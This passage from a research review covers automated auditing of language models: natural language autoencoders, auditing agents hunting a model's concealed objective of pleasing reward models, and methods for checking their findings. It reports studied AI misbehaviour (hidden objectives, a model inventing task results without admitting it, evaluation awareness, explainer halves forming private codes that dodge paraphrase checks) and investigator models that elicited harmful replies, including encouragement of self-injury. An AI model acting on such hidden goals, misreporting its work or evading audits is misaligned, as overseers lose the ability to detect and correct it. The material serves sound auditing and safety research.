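Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the model that hides its objective of pleasing reward models as a test with a known answer. In earlier tests of this model, success had depended on access to its training documents. The new agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could work without them. The researchers also kept the documents out of the NLA's training text, but the NLA began as a copy of the target model and so inherited whatever the target had learned from them.

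According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA but no training data found the objective in 12 to 15 per cent of runs. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and ran the NLA over the target's answer. Some of the explanations described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. These appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text showed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting them.

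Access to training data changed the results in an unexpected way:

| Data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA |
|---|---|
| None | From under 3% to 12–15% |
| Only the first-stage data, which included the documents about biases | No benefit, since search alone worked well |
| All the training data | Higher success rate |

Agents with all the data did worse than agents with only the relevant early data. Those with all the data seemed to assume the fault came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. Agents with only the early data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, and in that case the NLA was close to a distraction.

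The gain without training data is large in relative terms, but the agents still failed in at least 85 per cent of runs. The set-up was also favourable, because the researchers trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work on the same model had located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA for a later layer identified some of the target's habits but not the reward model behind them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have no earlier work to show which layer to use. The researchers also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old rules gave it too little weight. That change seems fair, but it means the results are not comparable with those of Anthropic's 2025 agents, which also had a different backbone and scaffold.

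The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found, but it gave them hints about what the behaviours had in common. Auditing agents most often fail at identifying that common factor.

### True themes and false details

NLA texts often contain false statements about the prompt. One explanation of the couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase the couplet did not contain. When the researchers checked the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims against the text, broad claims about theme were true more often than specific ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a critical test of the method, cites figures of 64 per cent for themes, 28 per cent for named entities and 24 per cent for details. Even the false claims were usually related to the subject. For a passage about Korean history, for example, the NLA named a real historical source that the passage did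 not mention.

A reader can check an explanation's claims about the prompt, but not its claims about the target model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes, give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and seek confirmation from other methods. They found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from an explanation also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

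Critics argue that the fault lies in the training signal. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation. The text can still wrongly describe what the activation does.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a model given a true explanation picked out the right activation from 40 candidates 95 per cent of the time, where chance is 2.5 per cent. But replacing the true explanation with a fluent version that contained one false claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by only 0.06 degrees, compared with almost 24 degrees when the replacement was the explanation of a different activation.

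This is largely because the false claim moved the reconstruction almost at a right angle to its existing error. If the reconstruction starts at a distance of 1 from the true activation and moves 0.1 at a right angle to that error, the new distance is √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005. The error grows by only half a per cent, so training penalizes the false claim only slightly.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a similar result for a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the reconstruction depended on as few as 2 per cent of the specific claims. In artificial tests with exact answers, the two halves of the NLA also developed private codes, in which a false statement carried information that the reconstructor had learned to use. Anthropic's team had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling them and translating them into French, and saw only small drops in FVE.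 Those tests would probably catch a code that depended on exact wording, but they would be less likely to catch one made of false claims, because a false claim keeps its meaning when translated.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that an NLA can score well on reconstruction even when almost all its claims are false. The researchers trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another for which Claude's first-stage guesses were deliberately false. The usual one reached an FVE of 0.70 and the other 0.68. Only 0.7 per cent of the second NLA's claims were true at the end of training, but the first NLA's share of true claims also fell, from 21 to 7.6 per cent, during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did remove irrelevant text. When the researchers added a sentence to every one of Claude's guesses saying that Carthage must be destroyed, it disappeared within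 100 rounds, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstruction.

A small amount of accurate text may account for most of the FVE. Even the false guesses usually included the correct last word of the passage, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph, which describes that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The experiment used a small, older target model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own run on that model. The Opus 4.6 NLA produces far more true claims but has a lower FVE of 0.61, which is further evidence that FVE is a poor guide to accuracy.

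### False alarms and the developers' response

False claims do the most harm in an audit when they concern something like deception or awareness of a test. Anthropic's team checked for such false alarms by running the NLA on transcripts of ordinary use. It flagged 2 of 50 coding sessions as showing awareness of an evaluation, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic reports that the rate of flagged awareness was below 1 per cent for ordinary chats and 26 per cent for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. The rate rose when the researchers steered Opus towards such awareness and fell when they steered it away. They regard the rate as a way to compare conditions, since nobody can observe what the model really believes.

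*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) is the closest thing to a reply to the critics. Mossing was one of the method's original developers. The two built 62 clerical tasks that could not be finished because information was missing, and kept the cases in which Qwen3-8B consistently invented a result without admitting it. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the NLA's text indicated an invention. The false-alarm rate on honest transcripts was about 1 per cent, so an auditor who collects 500 explanations of honest work should expect about five false alarms.

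Bazzani and Mossing also tried to make the explanations more truthful. After the usual 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, they trained the NLA for 50 more with an extra reward. For this reward, Claude Opus 4.8 read the passage and several possible continuations, then scored each explanation from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The share of true claims about the text rose substantially. When they applied the reward from the start, the verbaliser avoided errors by being vague. For example, it described a notice about a Korean language programme as an "academic event or presentation".

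This reward does not address the critics' main worry, because the judge ignores claims about the model's inner state, which it cannot check. Training for greater accuracy about the prompt might also make those claims more accurate, but the experiment cannot show that it does.

Bazzani and Mossing's results also support the critics on one point. With longer training, the NLAs became better at reconstruction but worse at revealing how Qwen had solved a math problem and when the author of a passage had lived. The researchers suggest that training may replace details useful for an audit with details more useful for reconstruction.

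Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) change the method more deeply in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They note that a reconstructor limited to a single vector will return an average, so two explanations that fit quite different sets of activations can earn the same reward. Their version, Flow-NLA, rewards an explanation for how well it predicts the whole range of activations that fit it. In tests on three model families, Flow-NLA limited the growth of false claims while keeping the gains in useful information.

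### How narrow these explainers are

Like the NLAs, Li and colleagues' describers and the oracles do a narrow job but started as general language models, usually copies or close relatives of the target. General models also helped to train the NLAs, first by writing the initial guesses and later, in Bazzani and Mossing's version, by judging accuracy. The success of these explainers therefore isn't evidence against the breadth version of the general-model requirement. More varied training improved the oracles, which is evidence for it.

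Using a copy of the target also limits how much compute a specialist can save. An explainer for a frontier model is about as large as the model it explains, and an NLA needs a second model of that size to train against. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Once trained, an NLA writes around 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token becomes impractical in conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens. The privileged-access results suggest that a model from another family would be a poor substitute unless someone first aligned its activations with the target's. They don't show whether a small explainer could read a much larger target.

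The lookup program in Li and colleagues' comparison comes closest to an explainer that is narrow in both ways. It finds the training feature most similar to the new one and repeats its label, without using a language model. It scored 58.5 for its match with the catalogue, compared with 76.2 for the trained explainer, and on whole activations it beat both Qwen3-8B and the 70-billion-parameter model. If most features resemble ones that already have labels, a program like this could do much of the routine work. However, it cannot describe anything new, and somebody had to produce the labels it repeats.

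These experiments make the single-model version look weaker. Sonnet 4.6 found the hidden objective several times as often with a separate explainer as without one. A general model has no direct way to interpret thousands of raw activation values from another model, so in this case the explainer did something Sonnet 4.6 could not.

### Choosing what to read

An explainer needs little help when the question and the place to look are both known. In the secret-word tests, the researchers fixed the prompts, took activations from the whole text and asked one question, without using an agent. In an open-ended audit, neither the question nor the place is fixed. Sonnet 4.6 therefore had to think of the prompts in the auditing game, decide where to apply the NLA, notice that one phrase among many paragraphs mattered and connect it with the chocolate. The agent could not choose the layer. The researchers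 chose it, knowing the answer.

*Would this change your answer?*, the test on natural behaviours, divided the work in the same way, and explainers did not improve the agent's predictions. The agent chose which parts of the conversation to read, up to 32 tokens at a time with an NLA, and wrote its own questions for the oracle. Karvonen and colleagues found that the answers influenced the agent's predictions. Some revealed a memorised association that explained the behaviour, but others misled the agent or left out what mattered, which cancelled the gains.

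A strong general model may also learn more from the text than a specialist learns from the activations. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's age group, historical period or native language. Qwen usually did better when it read an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations than when it read the writer's text, so the NLA revealed information that Qwen could not otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with the NLA's help. An explainer is therefore most useful when the text does not contain the answer, as with a secret word or a concealed objective, and the agent has to recognise these cases.

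## Which other components could be narrow tools?

A trained explainer does only one of the agent's six jobs. Narrow tools exist for the other five too, and some are older than interpretability agents. How well they work depends mainly on how much people decide in advance, such as which behaviour to look for or what form the answer will take.

### Models trained to provoke a stated behaviour

MAIA already uses specialised models, its image generators, to make inputs. Making text inputs is harder, because an auditor needs prompts that bring out a particular behaviour, and a language model may show that behaviour in only one conversation in thousands. To address this, AuditBench's scaffolded tools used a small general model to write many prompts at once. Another approach is to train a model only to write these prompts.

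In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and Johnson trained such models in two stages. The investigator first learned to work backwards from a behaviour to a prompt that could have produced it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded prompts that made the target more likely to show the behaviour. A model that finds one successful trick tends to repeat it, so each round of training also encouraged different prompts. The investigators succeeded on every item in the harmful-behaviours part of AdvBench, a standard test set, and had an 85 per cent success rate at making the target state falsehoods.

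In June 2025 Transluce extended this work to behaviours that a person defines in ordinary language. The targets were open-weight Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, according to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page on a mathematics education site. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on Transluce's research, Schwettmann explains that the investigator receives a rubric, a detailed procedure for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour, and that the rubric supplies the reward for training. One investigator learned to write as an anxious and depressed user, and Qwen responded by encouraging the user to injure themselves.

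This training is difficult when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a good prompt produces the harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and a poor prompt once in a million. An investigator that collects 100 replies to each will usually get no harmful replies, which gives it no basis for preferring the good prompt. Transluce addresses this with the *propensity bound*, a lower limit on how strongly the target tends towards the behaviour. The researchers calculate it by sampling replies from a second model instead of waiting for the target to produce a harmful one. This gives a smoother reward that can favour the better prompt much earlier.

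These investigators are narrow in function, but they are still language models. They also need a person or another model to name the behaviour first. 3Blue1Brown credits them with discovering previously unknown behaviours, in the sense that nobody knew the target would do what the rubric describes. Schwettmann points out that the method finds situations that can trigger a behaviour but doesn't measure how often those situations occur in real use.

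### What ordinary code can measure

Code already runs the target model, reads its activations and changes them. It can also replace a language model's judgement when a hypothesis is precise enough to test by counting. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. An automated method suggested that the newer version used more tables, and a text search confirmed this, finding tables in 0.7 per cent of the older version's answers and 13.9 per cent of the newer one's. A language-model judge had found the difference in 11.4 per cent of test cases, close to the 13.2-point gap from the text search.

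The same researchers checked a claim about short answers by measuring average answer length, which was 68 tokens for one model and 496 for another. But a text search can't detect unethical advice, because such advice has no fixed wording. The nearest narrow tool for detecting such behaviour is a trained classifier, which needs examples.

### Labels from a fixed list

*Network Dissection* (2017) introduced a way to describe vision neurons with no language model at all. It uses Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. A program finds the regions where a neuron's activation is in its top 0.5 per cent and compares them with the regions that carry each label. The score is the *intersection over union*:

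IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

If the neuron's regions cover 100 pixels, the cats cover 300, and 40 pixels belong to both, the score is 40 / 360, or about 0.11. This is above the method's threshold of 0.04, so the neuron gets the label "cat".

The later paper *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that the list has 1,197 classes, each corresponding to an English word. A neuron that responds to something outside the list gets the nearest wrong label or no label. To add a concept, someone has to mark it by hand on many images.

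*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaced the hand-marking with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP scores every image in a collection against every word in a list. A program then records a neuron's activation on the same images and picks the word whose scores best fit the pattern of activations. The method labelled all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, in under four minutes. On the same hardware, MILAN took 55 minutes and Network Dissection took more than four hours.

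Oikarinen and Weng's tests also show how much the accuracy of the labels depends on the list. They labelled the neurons in the classifier's final layer, where the right answer is the name of an ImageNet class, using the same neurons, images and method with three different lists. When the list was the 1,000 class names, CLIP-Dissect chose the right one 95 per cent of the time, and the average similarity in meaning between label and answer was 0.97, where 1 means identical. The similarity fell to 0.53 with 20,000 common English words and to 0.42 with Broden's words.

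Nobody has the right list of candidate labels for neurons deeper inside a network. CLIP-Dissect's labels were a good match for 65.5 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that a single word cannot describe some neurons, including those that respond to different things at different strengths.

CLIP has a narrow function, but it learned from captioned pictures of nearly everything, and the method relies on that breadth. The method identified the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons using photographs that contained no dogs. For subjects CLIP doesn't cover, it needs a replacement for CLIP. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) applies the method to breast X-rays with a specialist model and its own list of concepts.

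For vision neurons, these simple methods remain competitive with agents. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked paid workers which images showed the concept in each explanation, then measured how well the answers correlated with the neuron's activation across all images. Most earlier studies had checked only the images that activate the neuron most. Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", performed best overall. It beat recent methods based on large language models, a group in which the paper includes MAIA.

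The measure probably favors a weighted sum, which, unlike a single phrase, can reproduce different levels of activation. Two of the researchers had also devised the winning method. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that describing a neuron requires an agent. A weighted sum does not show what its terms have in common. This matters little for dogs and cats, but the hidden-objective audit depended on finding the common factor.

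### Working out a rule from examples

Proposing a hypothesis is easier to automate when the hypothesis has a known form. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each copy follows its own decision tree, which uses one to four of the fields. For example, a two-field tree might accept every red car, and any other car only if it has more than 200 horsepower.

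GPT-5.1 received ten random inputs with the target's decisions, in some conditions with the output of an interpretability tool as well, and wrote down a rule. GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 further inputs. Two ordinary programs attempted the same task. *Nearest neighbour* copies the decision from whichever of the ten examples is most similar. *Tree voting* generates many decision trees that fit all ten examples and takes a majority vote. These are the accuracies for targets that had no training in explaining themselves:

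| Who infers the rule | Extra information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Relevance patching | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | Gradients | 77.9% |
| Tree voting | The rule is a decision tree | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | Target's own attempt at an explanation | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | None | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | Logit lens | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | Circuit tracing | 73.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | None | 65.1% |

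Tree voting did about as well as GPT-5.1 given the same ten examples, since the two-point difference is within the margin of error. But its programmers had already specified the form of the answer, so it could find the rule by a search that needs no knowledge of cars. The nearest neighbour result shows what happens when a program isn't built to look for a rule. The obvious narrow tool to test against the best entry would combine tree voting with relevance scores, but the main comparison does not include one.

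The most useful extra information also came from ordinary code, in the form of gradients and relevance patching. Gradients estimate how much the target's answer would change if each field changed slightly, and relevance patching refines this idea. Zhong and colleagues examined why these two methods helped when other tools did not. For relevance patching, whether a field belonged to the rule explained about 56 per cent of the variation in the scores, after accounting for which field it was and its value. For the logit lens, rule membership explained 2 per cent, and which field it was explained 47 per cent. The logit lens mostly recovered what was in the input, which the agent could already read.

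More work by a general model added little. Claude Code made 78 attempts to improve the agent, which took about 25 hours and cost around $600, and gained one or two points over relevance patching. Its improvements included using a program to generate candidate rules.

All the methods struggled with four-field rules, with accuracies of 57 to 61 per cent. The two answers were only roughly balanced in these models, so always giving the more common one could score up to about 60 per cent. Ten random examples are probably too few to reveal such a rule, and neither GPT-5.1 nor the programs could choose better ones. Zhong and colleagues identify choosing examples as the next thing to test. *Pando* therefore compares ways of inferring a rule but leaves open whether a program could plan the experiments.

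### Turning a small network into a program

Two years earlier, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, had removed the language model from the whole process. Their system, MIPS, trains a small recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and keeps a running internal state. It then turns the network into a short Python program:

1. It searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly and simplifies its weights.
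2. It groups the internal states into clusters and looks for whole numbers behind them. States at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, all fit 1.5 × k + 0.2, with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5.
3. It searches for the simplest formulas that turn one state into the next and produce the output.

From a network that adds binary numbers, MIPS recovered the addition method taught in school, with one variable holding the carried digit. It solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not solve, while GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. GPT-4 Turbo had only examples of inputs and outputs, so the comparison does not show which would be better at interpreting a network. But MIPS produced complete and exact explanations, which later agents seldom do.

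MIPS has severe limits. When the clusters represent bits, it tries every way of assigning them to bit strings. Two bits give 4 clusters and 24 assignments, three bits give 40,320 assignments, and four give about 21 trillion. The largest network it needed had an internal state of 81 numbers, while a modern language model has thousands at every layer. MIPS also failed when a network stored a continuous quantity, such as a running majority, or when a few entries in its table of states were wrong. Michaud and colleagues say a person can still work out the formula from such a faulty table.

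### Comparing a model with its earlier version

When an auditor has the model from before fine-tuning, a program can search for what changed without a list of possible faults. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated pieces of text. At each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

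δⱼ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

They decoded these differences into words with the logit lens and a similar tool called Patchscope. They also added the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. For one model, which had picked up a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, the decoded words included "cat" and "kitty". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

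An agent built on GPT-5 used these results to work out what each of 33 models had learned:

| Information given to the agent | Broad purpose found | High grade for detail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, 5 prompts of its own | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts of its own | 39% | 1% |

Most of the success came from the subtraction and decoding. The agent ran no experiments of its own and only had to notice what the words and steered answers had in common, which a person could also do. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro made no clear difference. The pipeline also used small language models to set the strength of the steering and of Patchscope, but that is a bounded task.

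The traces come from fine-tuning on a single subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces. This supports the suspicion that planted faults are easier to detect than natural ones.

Kempf and colleagues tested two ways to compare models using only the models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. In the first, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, a program groups similar descriptions, and a language model summarises each group. In the second, a program finds which sparse-autoencoder features appear more often in one model's answers, and a language model puts the results into words. The two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the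 autoencoder method produced valid hypotheses more often than methods based on language models when there were more than two models to compare.

The autoencoder's hypotheses focused more on individual words and symbols. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the other method reported advice that was "unethical, dangerous, or harmful", while one of the autoencoder's hypotheses was that the model used more connecting words in sentences encouraging harmful actions. In the comparison of Gemini versions, the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens where the other reported more tables. Counting features can replace much of the search for a difference, but someone still has to interpret the difference.

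Both methods missed the planted behaviour in a model that assumes its user is a woman. The model almost never showed this assumption in its answers to the 1,000 prompts. An investigator who suspected the assumption could have written better prompts to test for it, but neither method has a step for that.

### A fixed loop in place of a planner

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of experiment by repeating the same procedure and changing only the concept tested. It labels neurons in vision models, starting with ten scored concepts. In each of ten rounds, Llama 3.1 8B uses the scores to generate a new concept, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. Finally, the language model generates a broader concept that covers the top three. For one neuron, the loop moved from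 "pool table" to "weightlifting" and then tried "physical exercise".

The researchers tested the labels with *CoSy*'s method, which draws new pictures from a label and checks whether they activate the neuron more than other pictures do. For ResNet-50, LINE scored 0.97 and CLIP-Dissect 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. This measure favours LINE because its loop also looks for concepts whose generated pictures activate the neuron strongly. Describe-and-Dissect, a one-pass method, did better than LINE on a different measure, the correlation between label and activation, for both networks trained to recognise places. On average, 25 per cent of LINE's concepts were missing from the predefined vocabularies, which gives some idea of how much a closed list leaves out.

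Zaigrajew and colleagues present LINE as a simpler alternative to MAIA, but their main benchmark does not compare the two. Because LINE's experiment is fixed, it cannot put a bow tie on a dog to test whether a neuron responds to the tie or the suit, and a label that covers only one of a neuron's two concepts may score as well as a complete one. A general model, although a small one, also still generates LINE's hypotheses.

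### Fourteen possible faults, or any fault at all

AuditBench's 14 behaviours offer a way to examine how an audit changes when the auditor has a list. No experiment has directly compared audits with and without a list, so what follows is mostly inference from how the benchmark works.

Suppose the auditor knows that a model has at most one of the 14 behaviours. For each behaviour, somebody prepares 50 situations that should bring it out and a classifier that recognises it. A short script can then run the audit, which takes 14 × 50 = 700 conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues did something similar when they built the benchmark. For each target, they generated 50 scenarios for its own behaviour, had a language model score each response from 0 to 10, and counted the responses that scored at least 5.

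An even narrower tool could probably do the scoring. The benchmark has enough example conversations for each behaviour to try training a small classifier to detect it. But the researchers did not test each target for the other 13 behaviours, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. If each of the 14 classifiers wrongly flagged 5 per cent of models without its behaviour, and their errors were independent, a model with none of the behaviours would have about a 51 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of being flagged at least once. With a 1 per cent error rate, that chance would be about 13 per cent.

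Now suppose the behaviour may be anything:

| Job | Closed list of 14 | Any behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Making test inputs | 50 prepared situations per behaviour | New prompts for each suspicion |
| Measuring | Code | Code |
| Describing results | A score from each classifier | Free text about whatever is odd |
| Proposing hypotheses | Already done by whoever wrote the list | Open-ended |
| Choosing the next experiment | Fixed order | Depends on the last result |
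| Judging and reporting | A threshold | Deciding what counts as a fault and when to stop |

Measuring is the only part that stays the same. Among Anthropic's first agents, the evaluation agent, which was told the behaviour, succeeded far more often than the investigator, which was not. This comparison gives a rough idea of the difference in difficulty, but it does not isolate the value of a list, because the agents, targets and standards of success all differed.

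A longer list would be of limited help. To cover faults like the AuditBench model's bias towards people from Anthropic, it would need an entry for each combination of user, subject and bias. With 1,000 types of user, 1,000 subjects and 50 biases, that is 50 million entries and, at 50 conversations each, 2.5 billion conversations. Transluce's trained investigators could reduce the number by searching for the user and subject that trigger a bias, but someone would have to name the bias first. A list written in advance would be unlikely to include "adds chocolate to recipes because it believes reward models like chocolate".

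Training a specialist to propose the hypotheses would require many models with different known faults, and AuditBench covers only 14 faults. A specialist trained on those might just learn to recognise them, which would turn the open audit back into a closed one. More varied planted faults might solve this, but the specialist's range would then depend on the imagination of the person or model inventing them. A narrow hypothesis-maker may still be possible, but to work on unfamiliar faults it would probably need training on something close to general knowledge.

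### A person as the planner

A person could take over the open-ended jobs and leave the rest to narrow tools, roughly as the successful human teams did in the 2025 auditing game. Activation differences would suit such an auditor well, because they produce a short list of words and some strange answers that anyone can read.

The main drawback of having people label neurons is the time it takes. CLIP-Dissect labels about 3,900 neurons in four minutes. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need 650 hours, or 16 working weeks. Having people check the labels is also expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that fully testing one explanation of one neuron would cost about $600 with three raters per image. They cut the cost of their whole study from an estimated $108,000 to $720 by choosing images carefully and allowing for the raters' errors.

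A few days of an expert's time is a small expense for a single audit of an important model, but repeated audits take much more time. AuditBench ran its agent 896 times with each tool. At an hour per run, a person would need more than 22 working weeks to test one tool. That person would also soon know all 14 behaviours, and would then be choosing from a known list.

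## Can an agent's findings be checked without trusting the model that made them?

People can check what an agent reports even when they can't do the whole investigation themselves. A check requires little trust in the agent if the evidence it uses comes from the target model. Whether such a check exists depends on the kind of finding.

| What the agent reports | How to check it | Source of the evidence |
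|---|---|---|
| A label for a feature or neuron | Predict activations from the label and compare them with the real ones | The target's activations |
| A causal claim about a component | Change the component and see what happens to the output | The target's output |
| A hidden behaviour | Repeat the prompts that produced it | The target's answers |
| No fault found | No test covers every possible fault | None |

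### Scoring a label by its predictions

The method that OpenAI used in 2023 to grade GPT-4's neuron labels, in which a language model predicts activations from the label alone, is called *simulation scoring*. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a program sets negative activations to 0 and converts the rest to whole numbers up to 10. The score is the correlation between the real values a and the predicted values s, where ā and s̄ are their averages:

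r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)²)

A perfect label scores 1, and a label with no relation to the activations scores about 0.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose an agent gives it the overly broad label "the word 'stop'". In a sample of six tokens, the feature's real activations are 10 for "don't stop", 8 for "won't stop" and 0 for four other words. From this label, the model predicts 9, 9 and four zeros, which have a correlation of 0.99 with the real activations. Adding "bus stop" to the sample, where the model predicts 9 but the real activation is 0, lowers the correlation to 0.72.

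Random sampling seldom finds such counterexamples. OpenAI's scores used ten texts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. If one text in 100 contains an ordinary "stop", there is about a 5 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵) that any of the five random texts does, so the broad label would keep its high score about 95 per cent of the time.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests 300 of OpenAI's labels, all with scores of at least 0.8, by deliberately searching for both kinds of error. On average, a neuron fired in only 64 per cent of the cases its label described, and the label described only half of the cases in which the neuron fired. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday, and also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia.

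The problem comes from how researchers choose the texts, since the correlation formula works well on a fair sample. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, made correct labels too broad by doubling the number of inputs each covered. With ordinary sampling, the correlation fell for 99.9 per cent of neurons, as it should. When half of the sample consisted of the most activating inputs, it fell for only 60 per cent. They also found that tests on images generated from a label instead favour labels that are too narrow, because the images can't reveal what the label leaves out. MAIA's evaluation used such images, although pooling the prompts from rival labels probably reduced the bias.

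Scores for individual features also vary with the sample. When van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features on different random draws of text, almost none of the variation in simulation scores came from differences between features that persisted across draws. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the labels affected scores much less than changing the text did. A single score is therefore weak evidence about a single label, even where the average over hundreds of labels is steady.

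Simulation scoring uses a language model but doesn't require trusting the model that wrote the label. Ordinary software measures the real activations, so a persuasive label scores well only if it predicts them. The predicting model can come from another developer, and it can be small if it only has to pick out which texts activate the feature, as in the detection test. At 2024 prices for GPT-4o mini, EleutherAI put the cost of scoring a million features at $125 with detection and $4,700 with simulation. The check is less independent if the two models were trained together, as in a natural language autoencoder, because they can develop a private code that raises the reconstruction score.

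### Changing the component

A label can predict a neuron's activations well even if the target model doesn't use that neuron. OpenAI acknowledged that its labels describe a correlation without explaining the mechanism, so even a high-scoring label could fail on unfamiliar text. *Ablation scoring* comes closer to a causal test. As *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes it, a program replaces the neuron's real activations with the ones predicted from the label and measures how much the target model's output changes. A good label should leave the output nearly the same. OpenAI used this resource-intensive test to check its correlation scores and found them a reasonable substitute.

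A stricter test is whether the neuron carries the concept in its label. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron labelled "years". The target model normally completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. Researchers then set the neuron to the activation it has when a word such as "college" replaces "2023". If the target relies on this neuron for the year, it should stop answering 2024. Even the labels OpenAI was most confident in mostly failed tests of this kind.

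Some features can be understood only by their effects. EleutherAI describes one that activates on a mixture of function words and punctuation, so no label for its inputs could predict well when it activates. It also raises the scores of "she", "her" and "herself" as the next word. The label "promotes female pronouns" would be correct but would fail a simulation test. Confirming it requires changing the feature and observing the model's next word.

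Anyone with access to the target can repeat an intervention, and its result is a number that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. The swap test for groups of attention heads has the same advantage. But the agent still decides which interventions to run and report. If it ablates a head on 20 prompts and reports only the three where the answer changed, each result is real but the conclusion is wrong. The checker therefore needs the agent's complete code and results, or has to repeat the intervention on new prompts.

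### Reproducing a behaviour

Claims about behaviour are the easiest to check, if the agent supplies its prompts. Suppose it reports that a programming assistant cheats on impossible problems. A person can write 50 new impossible problems and give them to both the assistant and an earlier version of it. If the assistant fakes solutions to 30 of them and the earlier version fakes solutions to two, the claim is right, however the agent arrived at it.

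Rare behaviours take more repetitions to confirm. If a target misbehaves in one conversation out of 1,000, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 100 repetitions will not show it. An agent should report how many attempts it made as well as the one that succeeded, so that people do not dismiss a true finding when they fail to reproduce it.

Confirming a behaviour and explaining it require different evidence. Asking a model for recipes can confirm that it adds chocolate to them, but only intervening on its features can link this behaviour to reward models.

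### When an agent finds nothing

When an agent reports that it found no fault, a reader has nothing to reproduce. The reader can see from the transcripts what the agent tried and judge whether it was thorough, but can't see what would have happened in situations nobody thought of.

Random sampling can test a limited claim that a target rarely misbehaves. If the target behaves well in all n randomly chosen conversations, then with 95 per cent confidence it misbehaves in fewer than about 3/n of such conversations. After 3,000 clean conversations, the limit is 0.1 per cent. This applies only to conversations like those in the sample, and only if the target behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. The sample might miss a fault that appears only when the user works for a particular company.

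Planted behaviours allow researchers to estimate how often an agent misses something. Suppose one model in five has a serious fault, and the agent finds 80 per cent of such faults and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model has a fault despite a clean report is

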